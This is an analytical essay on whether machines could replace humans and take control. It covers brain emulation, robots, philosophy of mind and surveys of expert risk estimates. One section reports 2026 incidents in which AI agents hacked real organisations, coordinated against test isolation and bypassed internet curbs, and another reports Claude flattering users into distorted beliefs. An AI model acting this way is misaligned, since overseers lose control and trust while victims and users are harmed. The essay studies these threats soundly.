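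Nobody has replaced a part of the human brain in the same way. The nearest attempt was in 2018, when researchers at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and the University of Southern California stimulated the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, in patients with epilepsy. They calculated the pattern of stimulation from each patient's brain activity, and recall improved by about a third. But the method needs a hippocampus that works well enough to record from and stimulate, so it assisted the tissue rather than replacing it.

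This reliance on living tissue is a problem for the assumption that the whole body and brain could be replaced part by part. A cochlear implant sends a crude signal, and patients' brains often need months to make good sense of it. Each successful implant therefore depends on a brain that can adapt. Success in a hundred people with one implant each would not show that one person could live with a hundred implants. As implants replaced more of the brain, less tissue would be left to adapt, so the remaining replacements would have to match the originals much more closely.

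### From a wiring map to a working copy

Uploading avoids this problem by copying the whole brain at once. Its technical name is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain's workings on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as producing the brain's outputs by the same internal causes, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same outputs.

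Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. A diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it, so a convincing imitation is poor evidence that anyone has copied the person.

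To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The table shows how far this work had progressed by late 2025. Its findings come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and its neuron counts are standard estimates.

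| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Wiring map | Largest recording of activity | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, about ten times over | About half the neurons | Basic behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain photographed; corrections continuing | About 80% of the brain | Eye control; swimming in response to moving scenery |
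| Fruit fly | 139,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons | Responses in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million neurons | Patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | Very small areas, in patients | Tests of scale only |

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's whole brain. It also contains 523 million synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal), roughly ten times as many as the fly has. A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, a little more than 19 doublings. Neuron count understates the difference between the two brains because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate.

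Tracing a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map and costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 each, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Weak convergence is likely to keep lowering the price, since AI now does much of the tracing and the newest methods make at most a tenth as many of the most important errors.

Even a cheap and complete map of a brain's wiring would not be a working copy of the brain. Electron microscopes reveal very little about which chemicals a synapse uses, which receptors receive them, or how readily a neuron fires. Researchers have to infer these properties, and many different combinations of them are consistent with the same wiring. The map records a single moment, whereas a living brain keeps changing its connections as it learns. It also omits the hormones and other signalling chemicals that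 spread through tissue and change how whole circuits behave.

A model of the fly brain shows how much researchers can do without these details. In 2024 Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, and his colleagues built a model from the fly's wiring map. They treated every neuron as the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts responded, as they do in a real fly. So wiring alone can predict the behavior of some reflex circuits surprisingly well. But the model doesn't learn and has no activity until someone stimulates it, so it is far from a copy of a particular fly.

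The roundworm is the best evidence that a wiring map isn't enough to emulate a brain. It has just 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, but forty years later models still reproduce only some of its behaviour. This may be partly because few people have tried, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. More money and staff would help, but nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy needs, so the amount of work remaining is unknown.

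To find the missing values, researchers need to record a living brain and then map that same brain. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. It has therefore doubled roughly every two and a half years, much faster than the seven-year doubling that Stevenson and Kording found for the number of neurons alone. Going from a million neurons to 86 billion takes more than 16 doublings, or about 42 years at the faster pace. This is probably optimistic, because light and electrodes reach only a limited depth in a large living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

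Memory and missing data limit brain simulation more than computing power does. Simulating a simplified mouse brain takes about 0.1 petaflops, or a hundred trillion calculations a second, which a single advanced chip can supply. But the chip has too little memory, and the data to fill that memory don't exist. Other groups have run networks close to the size of the human brain, but these use simplified neurons and show only that the hardware can run a network that large.

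Kurzweil's 2005 forecast looks weakest here. He expected brain scanning to yield an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and uploading to be possible by about 2040. Computers have become much more powerful, but brain scanning has not produced that model. Nobody has yet made a faithful digital copy of a worm, though the date for uploading hasn't passed and someone could still discover a shortcut.

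### Machine bodies, large and small

To replace humans, machines would have to maintain and reproduce themselves, so they would need bodies or factories that do physical work without people. Humanoid robots get most of the attention because they could use tools and buildings designed for people. Demonstration videos are weak evidence of what these robots can do, since they may show the best of many attempts or a robot under remote control. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely guided many of the robots' conversations and movements.

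The best-documented jobs are narrow. At a warehouse in Georgia, a two-legged robot called Digit carries plastic boxes between mobile robots and conveyor belts. Its maker, Agility Robotics, announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 boxes. That same month, the company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina in 1,250 hours of operation, or about 72 parts an hour. Both counts come from the companies themselves, but they describe months of paid work in real workplaces. In both places the robots repeated one task with familiar objects in prepared surroundings.

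Homes are much harder for robots because the objects and tasks keep changing. When 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it offered to have employees operate the machine remotely for chores it hadn't learned. When such a robot folds laundry, an employee may be controlling it. A remotely operated robot can be useful, but it moves human labour elsewhere rather than replacing it.

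In a 2025 essay, Brooks, a roboticist who publishes forecasts with specific dates, explained why he expects hands to remain a bottleneck. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people rely on them constantly to judge grip and force. Many companies train robots on videos of people working, but videos don't record what the fingers felt. If he is right, more video won't be enough. He could be wrong about the remedy, since better touch sensors or practice in simulation might supply the missing information. Moravec expected robots with roughly human abilities between 2030 and 2040, so his date has not passed. Robots that reliably carry boxes are some progress towards that goal, but they are far from being able to run and repair a chip factory.

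At the other end of the scale are Kurzweil's nanorobots, which he expected to scan the brain from inside during the 2020s. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects them to link the brain to computers in the 2030s. No one has put a robot of this kind into a human brain. Three recent devices each have part of what he needs:

- In 2018 researchers in China and the United States injected mice with folded DNA tubes that opened at a tumour and released a clotting agent. The tubes were truly nanoscale, but they carried no computer and nobody could steer them.
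- In 2025 engineers at ETH Zurich used magnets to steer a drug capsule through the blood vessels of pigs. The capsule was more than a millimetre wide.
- The same year, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan built swimming robots with their own computers and temperature sensors. Each was about 200 by 300 micrometres, while the brain's smallest blood vessels are less than 10 micrometres across.

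The devices small enough to fit in those vessels can't compute. The neuroscientist David Linden adds that the spaces between brain cells are too small for nanorobots to travel through. Robots could avoid this problem by staying in the bloodstream, but they would then have to detect individual neurons through the vessel wall. Bainbridge's survey puts even surgical nanorobots at about 2050, and so far this cautious estimate looks more justified than Kurzweil's dates.

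Nanomedicine has succeeded in a more modest form. Hundreds of millions of people have received vaccines in which fat particles about 100 nanometres wide carry genetic instructions into cells. The particles don't sense, steer or report anything, so they don't support the forecast about brains, even if a generous grader might count them as nanorobots.

### Whether thought depends on a living body

Some critics think the project of replacing the human body and brain rests on a mistake about minds. Segerstrale, in *Futuristic Scenarios and Human Nature*, objects that people can't be reduced to information, because they have bodies and emotions and depend from birth on nonverbal contact. Philosophers and scientists who defend *embodied cognition* develop this idea. They hold that the whole organism thinks as it moves, feels and keeps itself alive, and that the brain is only one part of the process.

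In its more modest sense, embodied cognition means that the body affects thought, which is certainly true. Hunger, hormones and heartbeat all influence decisions, and a brain without these signals would behave strangely. This makes brain emulation harder but not impossible, since engineers could also simulate the relevant parts of the body. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open how much of the body a faithful copy needs.

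The stronger claim is that thought requires life. In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson argues that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. A computer has no comparable need, so on this view it wouldn't have a mind, however well it imitated one.

Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury typically causes and that leads to distress and avoidance. Hilary Putnam, who developed the theory in the 1960s, pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its brain is very unlike a human one. If different biological materials can support the same mental state, functionalists see no reason why silicon couldn't. On this account, something can matter to a system that monitors its own condition and acts to protect it, even if the system isn't alive.

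David Chalmers supports this reply with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour would not change, including what she said about her experience. If that experience had been fading, she would be badly mistaken about it while otherwise thinking clearly, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. The argument is persuasive if a chip can copy everything relevant that a neuron does, but the worm and fly models have yet to show that this is possible.

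John Searle, a critic of functionalism, observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. A simulated brain might likewise produce no thought. Functionalists reply that thinking is more like arithmetic than rain, because a simulated calculation gives a real result. This reply works well for problem-solving. Existing AI systems prove theorems and write software without a living body, so life can't be necessary for that, although these systems learned from text written by people who had living bodies. It is much less clear whether the reply also works for feelings, and no measurement so far can settle the question.

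### Whether the person survives

Even if functionalism is true and an uploaded mind thinks and feels, it may not be the person who was scanned. Kurzweil regards a person as an evolving pattern, so whatever continues the pattern continues the person. But a computer can run the same pattern twice. Both copies would remember the same childhood, and each would claim to be the original, but they can't both be identical to one person, since they would soon have different experiences and could disagree with each other.

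Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and concluded that strict identity isn't what matters. On his view, a person has reason to care about a future mind that is suitably connected to her own memories and character, even if two such minds exist. This may comfort someone about to be uploaded, but it changes the forecast from "people will live on as machines" to "machines will have people's memories and characters".

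Current methods of mapping a brain at the level of synapses destroy it, which makes the choice starker. Kurzweil prefers to replace the brain gradually, which at least avoids a moment when the original dies and a copy starts. An upload's testimony couldn't show whether the original person had survived, because a perfect copy would sincerely report that it had survived either way.

### Which forecasts need these assumptions

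Kurzweil's merger depends on the first three assumptions in the list, and it fails as a forecast of human survival if any of them is false. Implants provide some evidence that machines can copy functions. The evidence that parts will together form a whole brain is weak, and the claim about survival remains a philosophical dispute. Uploading does not require replacing parts gradually, but it requires a copy of the entire brain and depends on the same claim about survival.

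Moravec's forecast that robots will succeed humans requires robots that can run an economy without people. They don't have to copy anyone's brain, preserve anyone's identity or feel anything. Failures in brain emulation therefore hardly affect the forecast, but today's humanoids do only narrow jobs, which counts against an early succession.

An AI that acts through software, money and human helpers does not need a human-like body. Forecasts about such an AI rely only on the weakest form of the first assumption, that a machine can do certain kinds of mental work without biological material. Evidence that nobody can upload a worm therefore does not weaken the forecasts of Good or of Kulveit and colleagues.

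Even an AI that could gain control without robots might need them to keep it. As long as people maintain the power stations and build the chips, they can in principle stop, and so reverse the machines' decisions. This protection is limited because refusing would take coordination, and rulers have always depended on workers who could have brought them down by refusing together. If people also relied on the machines for food and wages, refusing could ruin them as well, as in Kaczynski's argument. Capable robots would remove even this means of resistance, so progress in robotics is evidence about how permanent machine control could become.

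## What AI at work shows about the step from ability to control

AI systems now write software, advise air traffic managers and counsel people about their marriages. In 2026 some also broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. These cases are evidence about the weakest step in the forecasts, from replacing a human capacity to taking control. They differ so much that comparing them requires a common standard.

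### Three tests of control

For any particular system, the question of machine control comes down to three smaller ones:

1. Who sets the goal, and can still change it?
2. Who can reverse the system's decisions?
3. What would switching it off cost?

An autopilot passes all three tests because the airline chooses the destination, and a pilot who still knows how to fly can take over at any moment and lose little by doing so.

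A bad answer to only one of these questions does not amount to machine control. A city's water pumps get a bad answer only on the third, and they do not control the city. Being able to reverse a system's decisions is also different from being able to switch it off. A manager may be free to reject any single piece of advice from a system that her organisation could not manage without, while someone else may be able to unplug a machine at once but not undo what it has already done.

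### Ability at the laboratory bench and in the office

AI models score very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether they also help beginners do real laboratory work. The trial had 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

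On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though chance could explain a gap of that size. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it.

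The trial is weaker evidence against AI's usefulness than the headline figures suggest. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Still, the result fell far short of the predictions of experts and superforecasters, who had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others to finish. Although forecasters had underestimated AI at mathematics, they overestimated how much it would help beginners with laboratory work.

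One reason may be that the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Newer models or more practised users might do much better, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. But the trial shows that a high test score is poor evidence that a machine can replace a capacity in practice.

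People stayed in control throughout. The researchers set the tasks, and participants could ignore any advice. One group worked without AI, so the trial also measured what people lose without it. For the core tasks, that loss was too small to detect. People who had relied on AI for years might lose much more, since these beginners had not formed a habit of relying on it.

Software developers use AI far more heavily, and there too finished output has lagged behind activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If activity rose by the full 180 per cent, each release took more than twice as much coding as before.

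Part of the explanation may be that people still have to check the code. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law: when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed.

That bottleneck is also where people exercise control, because a reviewer who rejects code reverses a machine's decision before it takes effect. A company that wanted faster releases could let AI review the code as well, and if Vinge's argument about competition is right, some companies will. Slow releases may therefore be partly a result of keeping control. If releases suddenly caught up with coding activity and nobody had hired more reviewers, it might be because tools had improved or because companies had stopped checking.

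Anthropic also measures how much of its own AI research Claude has taken over. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does not control the work it leads, because people supervise it and can overrule Claude. Taking Claude off the research would slow Anthropic down but have little effect on anyone except those waiting for the next model.

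The figure is also hard to check, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. That is probably right, but it leaves outsiders dependent on figures from firms with a stake in the results. The trend also can't be extended very far, because at the pace of those six months Claude's share would pass 100 per cent in less than three more months.

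As AI's share of the work rises, people could have less time to check each part of it. The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people still set the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the smaller case, each employee would be responsible for the work of 100 people. An eight-hour day would leave less than five minutes to check what used to be one person's daily output, or about half a minute if the company did the work of 100,000. Employees could still set the goals, but to reverse most bad decisions they would have to rely on other machines to find them.

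### AI advice in US air traffic control

Airline passengers, unlike the Anthropic employees who chose to work with Claude, have no say in how the government manages air traffic. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART, software that predicts congestion and suggests changes to routes and schedules. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists analyse about 200 streams of data and send recommendations to a national command centre, which forwards them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to follow the recommendations, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

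Officials chose the tool's goal of reducing delays and cancellations. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* notes that the tool isn't meant to improve safety. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence built SMART, insists in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the machine never makes a decision. He compares the work to chess and says the software helps managers see four or five moves ahead.

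If the comparison is apt, managers will sometimes be unable to see why a recommendation is good, just as a weak chess player can't see why a strong program gives up a piece. They can refuse the advice, but they may have no grounds to. It would help to know how often they refuse, but the early results that AVweb reports include reroutings and savings, not refusals. A refusal rate near zero would be ambiguous, because the advice might be excellent or the managers might have stopped checking it. The FAA could find out which by slipping some bad recommendations into a training exercise.

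Staff also need to know how a tool fails before they can sensibly overrule it. The controllers' union said it had no part in designing or testing SMART, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). House Democrats complained in October that frontline workers had received limited training and asked for an audit.

At first, switching SMART off would have caused little disruption. By 10 November, when the FAA extended it to all 22 of the country's air route traffic control centres, it had helped to reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of 10 minutes. That is 30 hours of flying time in seven weeks, although SMART covered only the Washington area then. Switching it off may become more disruptive. SMART is part of a larger system, which FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence to Deploy State-of-the-Art Air Traffic Control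 Software* (2026) describes as the command centre's future "technological backbone". The contract runs for 12 years, and by the end of it many of the managers who planned traffic without such software will have retired.

Three days after the national expansion, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres, and the government stopped departures across the country. According to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The disruption lasted three days and affected 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. Many people suspected SMART. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, called the timing suspicious but said AI might have had nothing to do with it.

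The evidence so far suggests that ordinary network equipment caused the ground stop. In FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, FAA head Bryan Bedford blames a technician for forcing through the installation of a network device in Arkansas, which flooded the network with messages. His finding is preliminary, and the FAA has an interest in clearing its new SMART software. So does Air Space Intelligence, whose denial appears in Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*. But the contractor L3Harris, which employed the technician, had good reason to blame SMART if it could, and it blamed incompatible routers instead. The device's manufacturer says its product worked as configured. These organisations disagree about who was at fault, but their explanations all concern the telecommunications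 network.

Timing would have been weak evidence in any case. An outage stopped flights across the Northeast on the September day when SMART first went live, but it began with a blown circuit, and the backup line failed because a railway construction crew had cut it.

The ground stop is still useful evidence about dependence. The network had no goals and gave no advice, but nobody could run the airspace normally without it. If people came to depend as heavily on a system that also shaped their decisions, they might be able to refuse any one suggestion but not to give up the system. Air traffic managers could safely keep aircraft on the ground, whereas a hospital or a power grid can't simply stop.

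### When people hand over their own decisions

Unlike traffic managers, who are paid to judge the advice they receive, someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce has no training in judging its advice and usually no colleague to object. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

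A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for instance, Claude confirms a delusion, judges whether the user is a good person, or writes a message to a lover that the user seems to send unchanged. The most common severe kind, the potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They found signs of actual harm less often, with distorted beliefs that had taken hold in 0.048 per cent of conversations and actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and said the words weren't really theirs.

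These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000. They are also uncertain. Claude classified the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so ratings chosen at random would fall that close roughly 60 per cent of the time. Severe cases are so rare that even a few errors matter. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. Sharma and colleagues, however, think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

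Most users set their own goals and could close the window whenever they liked. In extreme cases, however, people asked Claude's permission for everyday decisions and addressed it as their master. More than one conversation in 10,000 showed severe dependence, meaning the user could not function without the AI. These people would lose a great deal by switching it off, and it is fair to say they had lost some control over their own lives.

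It is less clear that Claude had gained that control. Distorted beliefs arose most often because Claude flattered users and endorsed what they already thought. Claude can do a lot of damage this way without choosing what users come to believe. Friends, gurus and newspaper columnists also confirm people's delusions, but Sharma and colleagues didn't count how often, so the study has no human comparison.

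Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Since companies train models partly on what users like, they could unintentionally train them to encourage deference. The share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data cover only conversations on which users chose to send feedback, so the rise may reflect a change in who was sending it.

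Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment, which Landymore (2026) describes for a general audience in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. They suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflected what the people valued. Their data fit this argument about institutions only loosely, because it concerns work, where the measured risk was lowest. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 per cent of use. The measured risk at work may be low because the study looked for people who had handed over moral and personal choices, and would have missed a programmer who merely stopped reading the code.

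### Agents that acted without permission

Claude's users got answers to questions they had asked, but in the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had done things nobody asked for.

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, investigated independently. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than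 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

Other disclosures followed:

- On 30 July Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. Anadolu Agency reported this in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.
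- OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).
- On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

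The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest failure of human control over goals among these cases. OpenAI had set the agents a test, and they pursued an aim that nobody had given them. Sceptics can fairly reply that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, and that hacking the wrong target doesn't mean they had taken control. But this doesn't explain why hundreds of agents coordinated with one another when they were meant to be working separately. Even so, their aim was narrow and concerned the test itself.

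OpenAI could stop its agents but could not undo the break-in. It also did not work out that the agents were its own until a week after the attack ended, whereas a pilot usually notices within seconds or minutes that an autopilot has gone wrong. An off switch is useful only if someone knows there is a reason to press it. Once OpenAI knew, stopping the agents caused it some delay and did the public almost no harm.

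Reports from October concern agents outside the companies' own tests. Torres quotes the news outlet Axios as saying that large US banks had detected unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts, some of which appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. "Unauthorised" may mean only that the bank had not approved the agent. If a customer gives an agent her password so that it can pay her bills, it is still doing what she wants. Only agents that defy their own users are evidence of lost control, and Axios reports merely that some appeared to do so.

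Torres also relays Anthropic's warning that small AI models may be months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices, with no central way to shut them off. If that happened, people could lose the ability to stop a system even though nobody depended on it. So far this is a forecast. In their own incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents and so were in a position to stop them.

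### From local failures to control of society

The incidents show that machines can do things people did not tell them to do. Local and temporary loss of control happens, including at companies with experts on the subject and strong reasons to prevent it.

Such failures would grow into control of society only if they lasted, extended to decisions that affect most people, and became too disruptive to end. None of the cases combines these features. OpenAI's agents pursued their own aim but were easy to stop. Losing the air traffic network was very disruptive, but the network pursued no aim. Nothing observed so far shows whether a system will ever both pursue its own aim and be that disruptive to lose.

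Whether small failures grow also depends on how people respond. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and engineers changed aircraft designs in response. AI incidents could also help to prevent later ones, but only if somebody notices them and can still make changes. Raw incident counts are not enough to show whether things are improving. If companies ran ten times as many agents and reported three times as many incidents, the reported rate per agent would have fallen by 70 per cent, even though the incidents might have harmed more people.

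The public also sees only some of what happens, which distorts the picture in both directions. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep failures quiet, and they can't report what they haven't noticed. The attack on Hugging Face became public early because its victim disclosed it. An agent that misused its own developer's computers might leave no victim to do so. Known incidents are therefore disproportionately those that people caught, so their being stopped doesn't show that people catch most incidents.

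Other pressures make AI look more dangerous or more capable than it is. Researchers look for failures in tests designed to provoke them, and a company may benefit from a reputation for powerful AI even when the news is alarming. Commentators sometimes blame AI for failures with other causes, as happened after the ground stop. A company that studies the harm its product does, as Anthropic did with Claude, can look worse than a competitor that never checks. News coverage can also be inconsistent about simple facts. One headline about *When AI builds itself* put the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes at 80 per cent, and another put it at over 90 per cent.

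Hong and colleagues guarded against selective reporting by registering their main measure before the trial began. When AI made no detectable difference to that measure, they could not quietly switch to a more striking result. Companies could similarly commit in advance to reporting every incident of a defined kind and how many agents they were running at the time. Outsiders could then calculate how often agents escape control, how long it takes anyone to notice, and whether either figure is getting worse.

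## Expert surveys and step-by-step probabilities

Estimates of the probability that machines will take control of humanity rely on people's judgement, because there is no historical frequency to calculate it from. Some researchers survey experts and report the typical answer. Others split the outcome into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Both methods give probabilities well below 100%, but small changes to the survey wording or the list of steps can change the results substantially.

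### When machines could do all the work

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The group ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio covered it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

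| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 after screening | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

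Both date questions ask when unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, and both tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. The forecasts were 56 years apart in the latest wave and more than 60 in each earlier one. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that people who answered about occupations had just been thinking of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

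Readers can easily explain the occupations date in a way that the question's wording rules out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to ignore deployment.

The summary also depends on which answers an analyst uses. The 2023 wave's best-known result, an even chance by 2047, comes from the tasks question alone. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools both questions and gets a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Answers to the tasks question also varied with its format. Respondents who named the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34 years.

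The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, also runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters ("superforecasters"). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming they do agree, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

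If the chance of getting there at all is 80 per cent, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent rather than 50. The experts would therefore give even odds of getting there by a date somewhat after 2050.

Asking what a panel will agree on causes another difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario came closest to the truth, and the average answer was 23 per cent. The first report presented this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, which is very different. Someone who is certain that 23 per cent of panellists will choose that scenario should answer 23 per cent, even if she thinks there is no chance that it will come true. After critics objected, the institute restored the original wording, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

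### Extinction, disempowerment and control

Expert forecasts of when machines will become capable are relevant to the first of the four steps (that the trends continue) and the third (that machines replace human capacities). Surveys cover the fourth step, the transfer of control, only through questions about disaster. In the main AI Impacts question, respondents estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

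In the 2024 wave, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The mean is higher because some people gave very high figures. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that the answers varied widely, with a quarter of respondents at 1 per cent or below and a quarter at 25 per cent or above.

In 2023 the researchers tested how much the wording matters. They asked some people about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, and others only about cases where the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was 10 per cent for the narrower question and 5 per cent for the wider one.

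The doubling of the median from 5 to 10 per cent reflects only a small difference in the answers. People answer in round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median from 5 to 10. The share who gave at least 10 per cent was 47 per cent for the wider question and 51 per cent for the narrower one, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. The same caution applies to the apparent doubling of the risk between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the share giving at least 10 per cent was between 41 and 51 per cent, depending on the version. In 2024, with the versions pooled, it was 51 per cent.

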